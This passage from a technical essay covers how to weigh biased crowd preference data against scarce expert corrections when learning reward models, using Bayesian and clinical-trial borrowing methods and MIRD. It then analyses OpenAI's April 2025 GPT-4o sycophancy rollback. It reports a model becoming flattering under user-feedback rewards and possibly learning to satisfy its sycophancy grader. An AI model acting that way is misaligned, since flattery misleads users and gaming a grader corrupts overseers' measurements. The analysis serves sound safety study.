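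The choice also depends on which data the analyst wants to predict. In the HPV study, the cut posterior best predicted the infection survey, while the full posterior best predicted the cancer counts. Scoring γ on new crowd labels would likewise favour the crowd, so the analyst should score it on held-out expert judgments. Forty such judgments are too few. If the specialists' θ really is −0.5, a reward with that value has a log loss about 0.05 lower per correction than one with θ = −0.01, but the standard error of that difference over forty new corrections is also about 0.05.

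A single γ applies equally to every part of the reward. *Bayesian Modular Inference for Copula Models with Potentially Misspecified Marginals* (2026) uses several influence parameters, which suggests how a project might trust a crowd's judgments of accuracy but not of agreeableness. Each extra parameter must also be tuned on the expert data.

### Frazier and Nott's shrinkage result

Frazier and Nott (2023), in *Posterior risk of modular and semi-modular Bayesian inference*, have a formula for the amount of influence. They mix the two posteriors, with a share ω for the full posterior:

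P_ω(θ) = (1 − ω) · P_cut(θ) + ω · P_full(θ)

ω = min( 1, (variance of cut − variance of full) / (gap between their means)² )

The numerator is the precision lost by cutting, and the denominator is how far the crowd moves the estimate. The crowd therefore has little influence when the gap is large. In the running example, ω is 0.062/0.632, or about 0.10, and the estimate of θ is −0.42.

Frazier and Nott prove that, under certain conditions, this kind of mixture has an expected loss no higher than the cut posterior's. Point estimates from the cut posterior are then inadmissible, meaning that another method always does at least as well and sometimes better. The proof covers cases where the misspecification is mild enough that the analyst can't reliably tell which posterior is better. If the crowd's model is badly wrong, ω goes to zero as the data grow, and the mixture becomes the cut posterior.

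The guarantee doesn't cover the running example, which has only one unknown weight. It requires the precision lost by cutting, summed over all parameters, to be at least twice the loss in the worst single direction. With one weight, these two losses are equal, so the condition fails. A related theorem, for one particular measure of error, requires more than two parameters. A reward with many features could meet these conditions, but the analyst would have to check.

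The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The method did well in a simulation that targeted one parameter. The simulation had 100 groups of measurements, and the full model was wrong for one outlying group. The table gives the squared-error risk, multiplied by 100, for that group's standard deviation. The outlier became less extreme as the groups grew.

| Measurements per group | Cut | Full | Shrinkage |
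|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10.54 | 8,679 | 10.54 |
| 10 | 3.58 | 4.69 | 2.97 |
| 20 | 1.47 | 1.31 | 1.18 |
| 50 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.37 |

A method can improve the estimates without giving reliable error bars. Frazier and Nott show that, when the second source is biased, only the cut posterior's intervals for the shared parameter have their nominal coverage.

Different criteria can also lead to opposite decisions. Carmona and Nicholls analysed archaeological data on whether early Mesopotamian cities farmed more land less intensively, and Frazier and Nott analysed the same data. Carmona and Nicholls chose γ = 0.82, which is close to full influence. This put the odds in favour of the hypothesis at about 117 to 1, compared with 5.5 to 1 under the cut posterior. For the same coefficient, Frazier and Nott's formula gave a full cut. Their priors differed somewhat, but their aims also differed, since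 Carmona and Nicholls's method optimises predictions while Frazier and Nott's optimises the estimate of one coefficient.

### Power priors and robust mixture priors

Clinical trials have a similar problem when a small new trial borrows data from older ones. A common tool is the power prior, which *ANPP* (2024) traces to Ibrahim and Chen in 2000. It raises the likelihood of the old data to a power between 0 and 1, which is the same operation as tempering.

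The analyst can put a prior on the power and estimate it from the data. Shen (2023), in *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior*, proves that for generalized linear models the learned power converges to zero if the two datasets differ at all, and doesn't converge to one even if they agree perfectly. The Bradley-Terry model with a linear reward is one of these models. *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) also finds that a learned power never converges to one, the value for full pooling.

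However, convergence requires a lot of data, and forty corrections are not enough. In the running example, the power γ that best fits the gap is about 0.0007. But with a uniform prior on γ, which puts 99% of its probability above 0.01, about three-quarters of the posterior probability still lies above 0.1, and the estimate of θ is about +0.2. Shen recommends choosing a prior on γ that encourages borrowing when the sources agree and limits it when they conflict.

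A robust mixture prior instead allows for two possibilities, that the outside data are relevant or that they are not. Weru, Kopp-Schneider and colleagues (2024), in *Information borrowing in Bayesian clinical trials*, write it as

P(θ) = w · P_outside(θ) + (1 − w) · P_vague(θ)

For rewards, the outside component would be the crowd's posterior, and the specialists' corrections would be the new data. Bayes' rule updates w according to how well each component predicted the corrections:

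new w = w · m_outside / ( w · m_outside + (1 − w) · m_vague )

Here m is the probability of the corrections under each component. Suppose w starts at 0.5 and the vague component is centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1.6, which makes it about as informative as one correction. The crowd's weight then falls to 0.04, and the estimate of θ is −0.46 with a standard deviation of 0.29. The posterior has two peaks, a broad one near −0.5 and a narrow one near +0.3. Weru and colleagues interpret strong peaks of this kind as a sign of unresolved conflict, so the mixture is more informative than a pooled posterior in which the conflict is not visible.

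Making the vague component even vaguer increases reliance on the crowd, although it looks cautious. With a standard deviation of 100, the component spreads its probability so thinly that it predicts the corrections worse than the crowd does, so the crowd's weight rises to 0.71 and the estimate to +0.07. With a standard deviation of 1,000, the weight is 0.96 and the estimate is +0.26. This is an instance of Lindley's paradox, and it is why *On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component* (2025) recommends choosing the component's prior weight and spread together.

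*Comparison of Bayesian methods for extrapolation of treatment effects* (2025) describes using a conflict check to set the weight. The analyst gives the vague component the smallest weight at which the new data no longer conflict with the mixture. In the example, a two-sided test at the 0.05 level requires a weight of only about 6%, which gives an estimate of about −0.19. The check is easy to pass, so this rule still leaves the crowd with a lot of influence.

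### Correcting cheap labels with doubly labelled items

All these methods need an assumption about the crowd's bias. Prediction-powered inference measures the bias directly, on items that both sources have labelled. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the estimator in a form equivalent to

estimate = λ · (average cheap label on the other items) + average of (expert label − λ · cheap label) on the shared items

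λ sets how much the cheap labels count. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, however biased the cheap labels are. A lean raises the first term and lowers the second by the same amount.

Suppose specialists also judge 200 of the crowd's pairs. On these, the specialists choose the more agreeable reply 38% of the time and the crowd 57%. With λ = 1, the analyst subtracts the 19-point gap from the crowd's rate on the remaining pairs, which gives about 38%. This estimate is right on average but less precise than using the specialists alone, with a standard error of 4.9 percentage points instead of 3.4.

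The correction doesn't help here because every pair in the example is alike, so the crowd's choice on a particular pair doesn't help predict the specialist's. Cheap labels improve precision only if they track how expert judgments vary from item to item. If the two have correlation ρ and cheap labels far outnumber expert ones, the best λ divides the variance by about 1/(1 − ρ²). A correlation of 0.6 therefore reduces variance about as much as collecting 50% more expert labels, and a correlation of 0.9 about as much as collecting five times as many. A crowd with a large bias can still be useful if it ranks items much as the experts do.

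A refinement called PPI++ estimates λ from the data. With enough data, it should do at least as well as using the expert labels alone. But *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites evidence that the method can do worse than ordinary inference when there are very few expert labels, and its software doesn't report results with fewer than 15. Above that limit, each of its tests kept its stated false-alarm rate across 2,046 simulated scenarios with varying amounts of bias and noise.

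The shared items also have to be representative of the rest. If specialists reviewed only drafts that had already drawn complaints, the correction would apply to those drafts and not to ordinary ones. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most of this work assumes people chose the items independently of earlier answers, and extends the method to rankings in which each comparison depends on the previous one.

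The forty corrections would qualify only after the crowd had judged the same drafts. The usual formula then estimates an average, such as how often specialists prefer the warmer reply. To learn reward weights, the analyst could apply the same formula to the average log loss and find the weights that minimise the result.

### Pooling whenever the check passes

Many analysts would follow a simpler rule: pool the sources if they pass a conflict check, and otherwise use only the expert feedback. Clinical statisticians call this test-then-pool. *Dynamic Borrowing Method for Historical Information Using a Frequentist Approach* (2023) describes the standard version, which pools the old and new control groups unless the difference between their averages is statistically significant.

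In the running example, the check fails, so the rule gives −0.5, as the cut posterior does. The rule does badly with smaller biases, because forty corrections are often too few to detect them. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error in θ for several methods when the crowd's true lean is known, assuming forty corrections, 10,000 comparisons and the normal approximation.

| Method | No lean | Lean of 0.25 | Lean of 0.5 | Lean of 0.8 |
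|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always pool | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Experts only | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Pool if p is above 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Tempering, γ = 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| Bias term, τ = 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Shrinkage | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.29 |

Test-then-pool is more accurate than the experts alone only when the crowd's bias is very small. With a bias of 0.5, the check passes almost half the time, and each time it does, the whole bias enters the reward. Shrinkage has a milder form of the same problem, as one might expect where its guarantee doesn't apply.

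The rule's error bars are worse than its estimates. When the test passes, the analyst reports the pooled standard error of 0.02, which doesn't account for the test. The stated 95% interval then contains the true θ only 14% of the time if the lean is 0.25, and 49% of the time if it is 0.5. Even with no lean, coverage is about 90%, because the rule switches to the experts when their estimate is unusually far from the truth. *Error-Controlled Borrowing from External Data Using Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) reports the corresponding result for trials, where uncorrected test-then-pool raises the false-positive rate even when the sources agree perfectly. With the bias term, coverage stays between about 92% and 97% for all four leans in the table.

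*On the use of non-concurrent controls in platform trials* (2022) notes that the analyst can set the test's threshold according to how much they already trust the extra data. Raising the threshold from 0.05 to 0.20 makes pooling rarer, but it increases coverage only from 14% to about 36% when the lean is 0.25.

Another repair is to pool only if the sources pass an equivalence test. *Data Fusion with Distributional Equivalence Test-then-pool* (Yang, Liu and Evans, 2026) develops a version that controls the error rate of the final analysis and has more power than standard test-then-pool. But this approach also needs expert data. If a project has forty corrections and a standard error of 0.25, the usual test can never show that the gap is smaller than 0.41, even if the two estimates are identical. With a margin below 0.41, the project would never pool.

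### What continuous discounting costs

Gradual discounting avoids a sudden switch between ignoring the crowd and fully trusting it, but it loses most of the crowd's precision when the crowd is right. With τ = 0.5 and no lean, the typical error is 0.20, ten times what it would be with pooling. Weru and colleagues point out that no borrowing method can improve on the trusted data in every case, and that methods that gain power usually do so by allowing more false positives.

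*Externally Controlled Trials* argues that this limit may not hold in models more flexible than those in the original proof. But the running example, with one parameter and normal errors, is close to the simple cases the proof covers. The review also reports that adaptive weighting can give nearly optimal estimates but generally can't give shorter valid intervals without further assumptions. It still defends these methods, arguing that partial protection against a biased source is better than pooling with no protection.

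Every method also has a setting (γ, τ or the weight of a mixture) that the data can't fully determine. Trying several values and keeping the most convenient answer creates the same selection problem as test-then-pool. It is safer to fix the setting in advance, using earlier crowds if possible, and to report where the conclusion would change. In the running example, the estimate of θ is negative when τ is above about 0.19, and the probability that θ is negative reaches 95% when τ is about 0.59. A reader who thinks crowds rarely lean by more than 0.1 will draw a different conclusion from one who has seen them lean by 0.8, but both can see that they disagree about how far crowds lean.

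## Acting while the conflict is unresolved

A project may have to train or release an assistant before anyone knows whether the crowd or the specialists are right about agreeableness. Discounting the crowd gives a usable estimate of θ only if someone assumes how far crowds lean. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that the system should instead become less certain about the reward. In their example, Alice asks for avocado toast but eats cake. The system would treat the toast reward, the cake reward and various compromises as possible, and act sensibly while it learns more.

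### What the broader distribution should contain

A household robot can't settle every question about the reward before it starts work. Its owner would be annoyed if it had to learn how to paint the walls before it would bake a cake. The robot therefore has to earn reward now, ask useful questions and avoid destroying options it may want later. Krasheninnikov and colleagues derive four desiderata for a reward distribution from these needs:

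1. **Mixtures.** Each source may be wrong about different features, so the distribution should include every reward that takes some weights from one source and the rest from the other.
2. **Intermediate trade-offs.** If the sources disagree about how much one feature is worth in terms of another, the distribution should include the exchange rates in between.
3. **Agreed behaviour.** Where both sources lead to the same behaviour, the rewards in the distribution should lead to it too.
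4. **Balance.** The behaviours that the two sources favour should come up about equally often.

The second desideratum matters most when the system asks questions. Suppose Alice says she wants the shortest flight but has usually bought cheap ones. She can pay $1 for a 9-hour flight, $2 for 5 hours, $6 for 2 hours or $9 for 1 hour. Her statement favors the $9 flight, while her past purchases favor the $1 flight. A system that considered only the two rewards inferred from these sources would never offer the middle flights, though the $2 flight is best if an hour is worth a dollar to her. Asking whether she would pay $4 more to save three hours would show whether she prefers one of the two cheaper flights or one of the two more expensive ones.

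### How MIRD draws a reward

Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), starts with one reward function from each source and mixes the behaviour they produce, not their weights. To draw one reward, it

1. draws a number b between 0 and 1 from a beta distribution;
2. simulates a set of trajectories (sequences of states and actions), each of which follows the first source's reward with probability b and otherwise the second's;
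3. fits a single reward to the whole set, as if one noisily rational person had produced it.

Repeating this gives the distribution. The fitting method finds a reward that reproduces the average feature counts of the simulated trajectories. If F(θ) is the list of feature counts expected from acting on θ, every sampled reward therefore satisfies

F(θ) = α · F(θ₁) + (1 − α) · F(θ₂), for some α between 0 and 1

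The true reward is a weighted sum of features, so the true return from acting on any sampled reward lies between the returns from the two original rewards. This gives MIRD its worst-case guarantee:

lowest true return from any sampled reward = lower of the true returns from θ₁ and θ₂

The guarantee holds if the system acts as randomly as the fitting step assumed. Even then, if acting on the crowd's reward would be disastrous, MIRD ensures only that the result is no worse than that.

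If each trajectory in the running example is one choice between two equally accurate replies, the more agreeable reply is chosen 57.4% of the time under the crowd's reward and 37.8% under the specialists' reward. An even mixture gives 47.6%, which corresponds to θ = −0.10. With the beta distribution from the published experiments and many simulated choices per draw, the sampled values of θ average −0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.28, and about 42% are positive. Pooling gave 0.295 with a standard error of 0.020.

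Unlike the pooled standard error, the spread now grows with the gap between the sources. But MIRD does not use each source's own standard error, so two imprecise sources that happened to agree would produce a narrow distribution. An analyst could avoid this by drawing the two starting rewards from the sources' posteriors.

### Informativeness against robustness

MIRD simulates trajectories from the two original rewards, and its variant MIRD-IF also simulates them from every mixture of the two sources' weights. Krasheninnikov and colleagues compared both with simpler methods, including adding the two rewards and a Gaussian method, which pools them with equal standard errors. None of the methods they tried fully meets all four desiderata.

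| Desideratum | MIRD | MIRD-IF | Adding | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtures | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Intermediate trade-offs | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Keeps agreed behaviour | Feature by feature | Only if every mixture agrees | Only if the sources agree on all features | No |
| Balance | Yes | Yes | No | No |

They tested the methods in Cooking, a small gridworld where a robot can turn flour into dough and dough into cake or toast, or turn flour directly into pasta. None of these steps is reversible. The robot picks the action a that maximises

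Q(s, a) − λ · (expected loss of attainable reward from a, compared with doing nothing)

Here Q(s, a) is the long-run reward expected after action a in state s, and λ sets how much weight the robot gives to keeping its options open. The penalty applies to single actions, not whole plans, so the robot can begin a plan and pause before the step that would rule out an option.

In one test, the first source strongly favoured cake, the second strongly favoured toast, and both mildly liked pasta. With MIRD, the robot made dough, which keeps cake and toast possible but rules out pasta. That is the right choice if at least one source is broadly correct. With MIRD-IF, the robot left the flour alone, because each source might have made its own mistake about its favourite dish, in which case pasta would be best. A method that relies more on what the sources agree about gives less protection against errors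 in both.

A reward distribution that is too broad can also stop the robot from doing anything useful. When both sources favoured cake, with weights of about 0.1 and 1, the robot baked it under every method except the Gaussian one. The Gaussian method gave cake a weight of about 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.71, which implied a 22% chance that cake was bad, so the robot didn't bake.

In the last test, a reward of 1 for toast conflicted with a reward for cake that ranged from 0.01 to 0.7. The desired behaviour was to make dough and stop. Adding the rewards always led to toast. MIRD and MIRD-IF led to toast least often, although they sometimes did nothing because the fitted reward made dough look harmful.

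These results come from one toy environment and five random seeds. The robot had an exact model of what each action would do, and the program could list every state. Each draw requires a new reward fit, which would take a lot of compute for a language model. Krasheninnikov and colleagues didn't test how well the distributions help choose questions, although this was one of the two main uses they intended.

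MIRD also gives the sources equal weight by default, so 10,000 crowd comparisons count as much as forty specialist corrections. This prevents the crowd data from dominating because of its volume, but forty careless corrections would get the same weight. An analyst can favor one source by choosing an uneven beta distribution, but the method offers no way to decide how uneven it should be.

If the assistant has to make a one-off choice of reply now and can't ask anything, the reply that maximises expected reward depends only on the average θ of −0.10, however wide the spread. The spread matters when someone can ask, wait or undo the choice.

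### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI could have done all three in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) says the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback probably amplified the problem because it can favour agreeable replies.

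The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings therefore probably contributed, but they haven't been shown to be the only cause. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* cites Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, who said the system message used at launch also had unintended effects. OpenAI chooses the relative weights of its reward signals, so this wasn't strictly pooling, but a plentiful signal can overwhelm a more careful one in either case.

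Before launch, tests on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good, and the small share of users who got the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", and some were concerned about its tone and style. According to OpenAI, no one explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and no launch evaluation measured it. The company launched because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

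Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe a more specific warning in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Three employees told them that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created an internal channel to discuss the update's sycophancy. According to the article, this happened before the launch decision. Both accounts could be true if the word "sycophancy" never appeared in the formal test results, but they leave it unclear how much the decision-makers knew.

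The rollout ended on Friday 25 April. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, and OpenAI changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to treat problems with deception or personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good.

Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, estimates that such a launch review involves hundreds of signals and argues that researchers are inclined to trust what they can measure over a gut feeling. The testers' unease was therefore easy to outweigh, much as forty corrections are easy to outweigh in a pooled reward.

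### Deciding the response in advance

OpenAI had already seen the favourable A/B results when it decided how much the testers' unease should count. A project can avoid this by writing down, before the check, what result will count as a conflict and what it will do in response. In the running example, the rule might be to keep the current assistant and commission a fixed set of further judgments if the p-value is below 0.05.

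The threshold should depend on how disruptive the response to an alarm is. With forty corrections, raising the threshold from 0.05 to 0.20 increases the chance of detecting a true gap of 0.5 from about 51% to 76%, but quadruples the false alarms when there is no gap. That could be worthwhile if an alarm triggers two days of review, but may not be if it cancels a release.

OpenAI has since tried fixing its criteria in advance for a related problem. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had a new model answer the latest message in past ChatGPT conversations, then used the answers to forecast how often it would misbehave. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, along with the statistical tests. They also calculated how rare a new kind of misbehaviour could be and still be caught, assuming their audit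 would find any kind that appeared at least ten times. In about 700,000 sampled replies, misbehaviour that occurs in 0.003% of replies has a 99.5% chance of appearing that often.

The team improved the simulation after the model's release and filed new forecasts before looking at the outcomes. After looking, they found and corrected two errors in the comparison data, which moved one p-value from 0.006 to 0.047, and they no longer call that result confirmatory. Fixed rules can still work after amendments like these if the team records what changed and what it had already seen.

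### Buying judgments that could change the decision

The testers in April 2025 had an impression but, as far as OpenAI has described, no count that anyone could compare with the A/B results. A blind comparison would have provided one. Suppose users prefer the new version 55% of the time, but testers who don't know which version is which prefer it in only 17 of 50 pairs. That result would be harder to dismiss than an impression, because it is about three standard errors below what the users' rate predicts.

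It also matters who rates the answers. Lambert quotes the researcher John Schulman, who suspects that sycophancy arises when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer. A project could test this cheaply by asking other people to rate the same exchanges.

Further judgments are worth buying only if some possible result would change what the project does. Suppose the project must decide whether to release a version that is one unit more agreeable, and it considers θ = +0.3 and θ = −0.5 equally likely. Releasing would lose 0.10 per reply on average, so without more evidence it should keep the current version. A study that identifies the right value 80% of the time is worth 0.07 per reply. The project would release only after a favourable result, which gives it a 40% chance of gaining 0.3 and a 10% chance of losing 0.5. If the project were already 95% sure that θ is −0.5, the same study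 would be worth nothing, because even a favourable result wouldn't justify the release.

OpenAI obtained more expert judgment after the rollback. It worked with over 90 physicians on standards for evaluating conversations, according to OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025). OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes later work with more than 170 mental health experts, which reduced responses that fell short of the desired behaviour by 65% to 80%.

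OpenAI also began to measure sycophancy directly and to use the score as a training reward. In its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the sycophancy score on fixed prompts is 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for its successor. In early tests on real traffic, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. If the same grader supplied both the reward and the measurement, part of the improvement could come from the model learning to satisfy the grader.

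### Keeping the decision reversible

OpenAI could limit the damage within days because it still had an earlier version to restore. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this version, from late March, was also sycophantic, and that OpenAI didn't want to go back further and lose improvements in mathematics, science and coding. A fallback helps only if it is sound itself, so a project should run its conflict check on the fallback as well as on the candidate.

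The effects of a reward can also persist after it is removed. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a model's habit of mentioning goblins to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality, which favoured replies with creature metaphors. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. The habit spread to other settings, probably helped by the reuse of model-written replies as training data. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so the company had to suppress the habit in that model with an instruction. To undo the crowd's influence on agreeableness, a project would need to record which later datasets contain replies from a model trained on the crowd's reward.

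Withdrawing a model causes problems of its own. Lambert recounts in *Lecture 13* that when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, the backlash was so strong that OpenAI restored the old model for paying users within about 24 hours. A rollback also can't undo the effects a model has already had on users. A small opt-in trial, which OpenAI now plans for some updates, exposes fewer people while the conflict is unresolved.

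### Who may overrule a flag

There will sometimes be good reason to launch despite a flag. The rule should name in advance who can make that decision and require them to write down their reason and what evidence would show that the decision was a mistake. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by April 2025, how often people returned to ChatGPT had become an important measure for the product team. A person whose success depends on that number has an incentive to discount a warning about flattery, so they shouldn't be able to overrule the flag alone. The project can also use the written record to check later how often the flags it overruled were right.

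### False alarms

A rule that lets expert unease block a launch will also block some good updates. Suppose one update in ten has a serious fault, and testers flag 80% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones. Out of 100 updates, they would flag 8 faulty ones and 18 sound ones. Blocking every flagged update would be worthwhile only if releasing a faulty one does more than 2.25 times as much harm as holding back a sound one. For a product with hundreds of millions of users, the harm seems likely to be that large for serious faults but not for a slightly irritating tone.

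The forecasts by Williams and colleagues allow a rough test of different thresholds on real data. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, six of the 20 categories of misbehaviour became at least 60% more common. The table shows what would have happened if OpenAI had flagged every category whose forecast rose by at least a given amount.

| Flag if the forecast rises | Flags | Large increases caught | False alarms |
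|---|---|---|---|
| At all | 9 | 4 of 6 | 5 |
| By at least 30% | 4 | 3 of 6 | 1 |
| To at least double | 1 | 1 of 6 | 0 |

Even the most sensitive rule misses two increases, because the forecasts for those categories showed decreases. One was in emotional reliance, where the forecast was 10.6 cases per 100,000 replies and the actual rate was 32.1. Sycophancy wasn't among the 20 categories, and emotional reliance is perhaps the closest to it. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) acknowledges that occasional large errors also make a predicted increase harder to act on, since the increase may be an artefact of the simulation.

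A graded response reduces the harm from false alarms while still acting on every flag. In the example with 100 updates, suppose the project first runs a short blind comparison on each of the 26 flagged updates, and this confirms 80% of the real faults and 20% of the false alarms. If the comparison's errors are independent of the testers', the project would block about ten updates instead of 26, and about six of the ten would be faulty. Compared with blocking every flagged update, it would release between one and two more faulty updates but hold back about 14 fewer sound ones.
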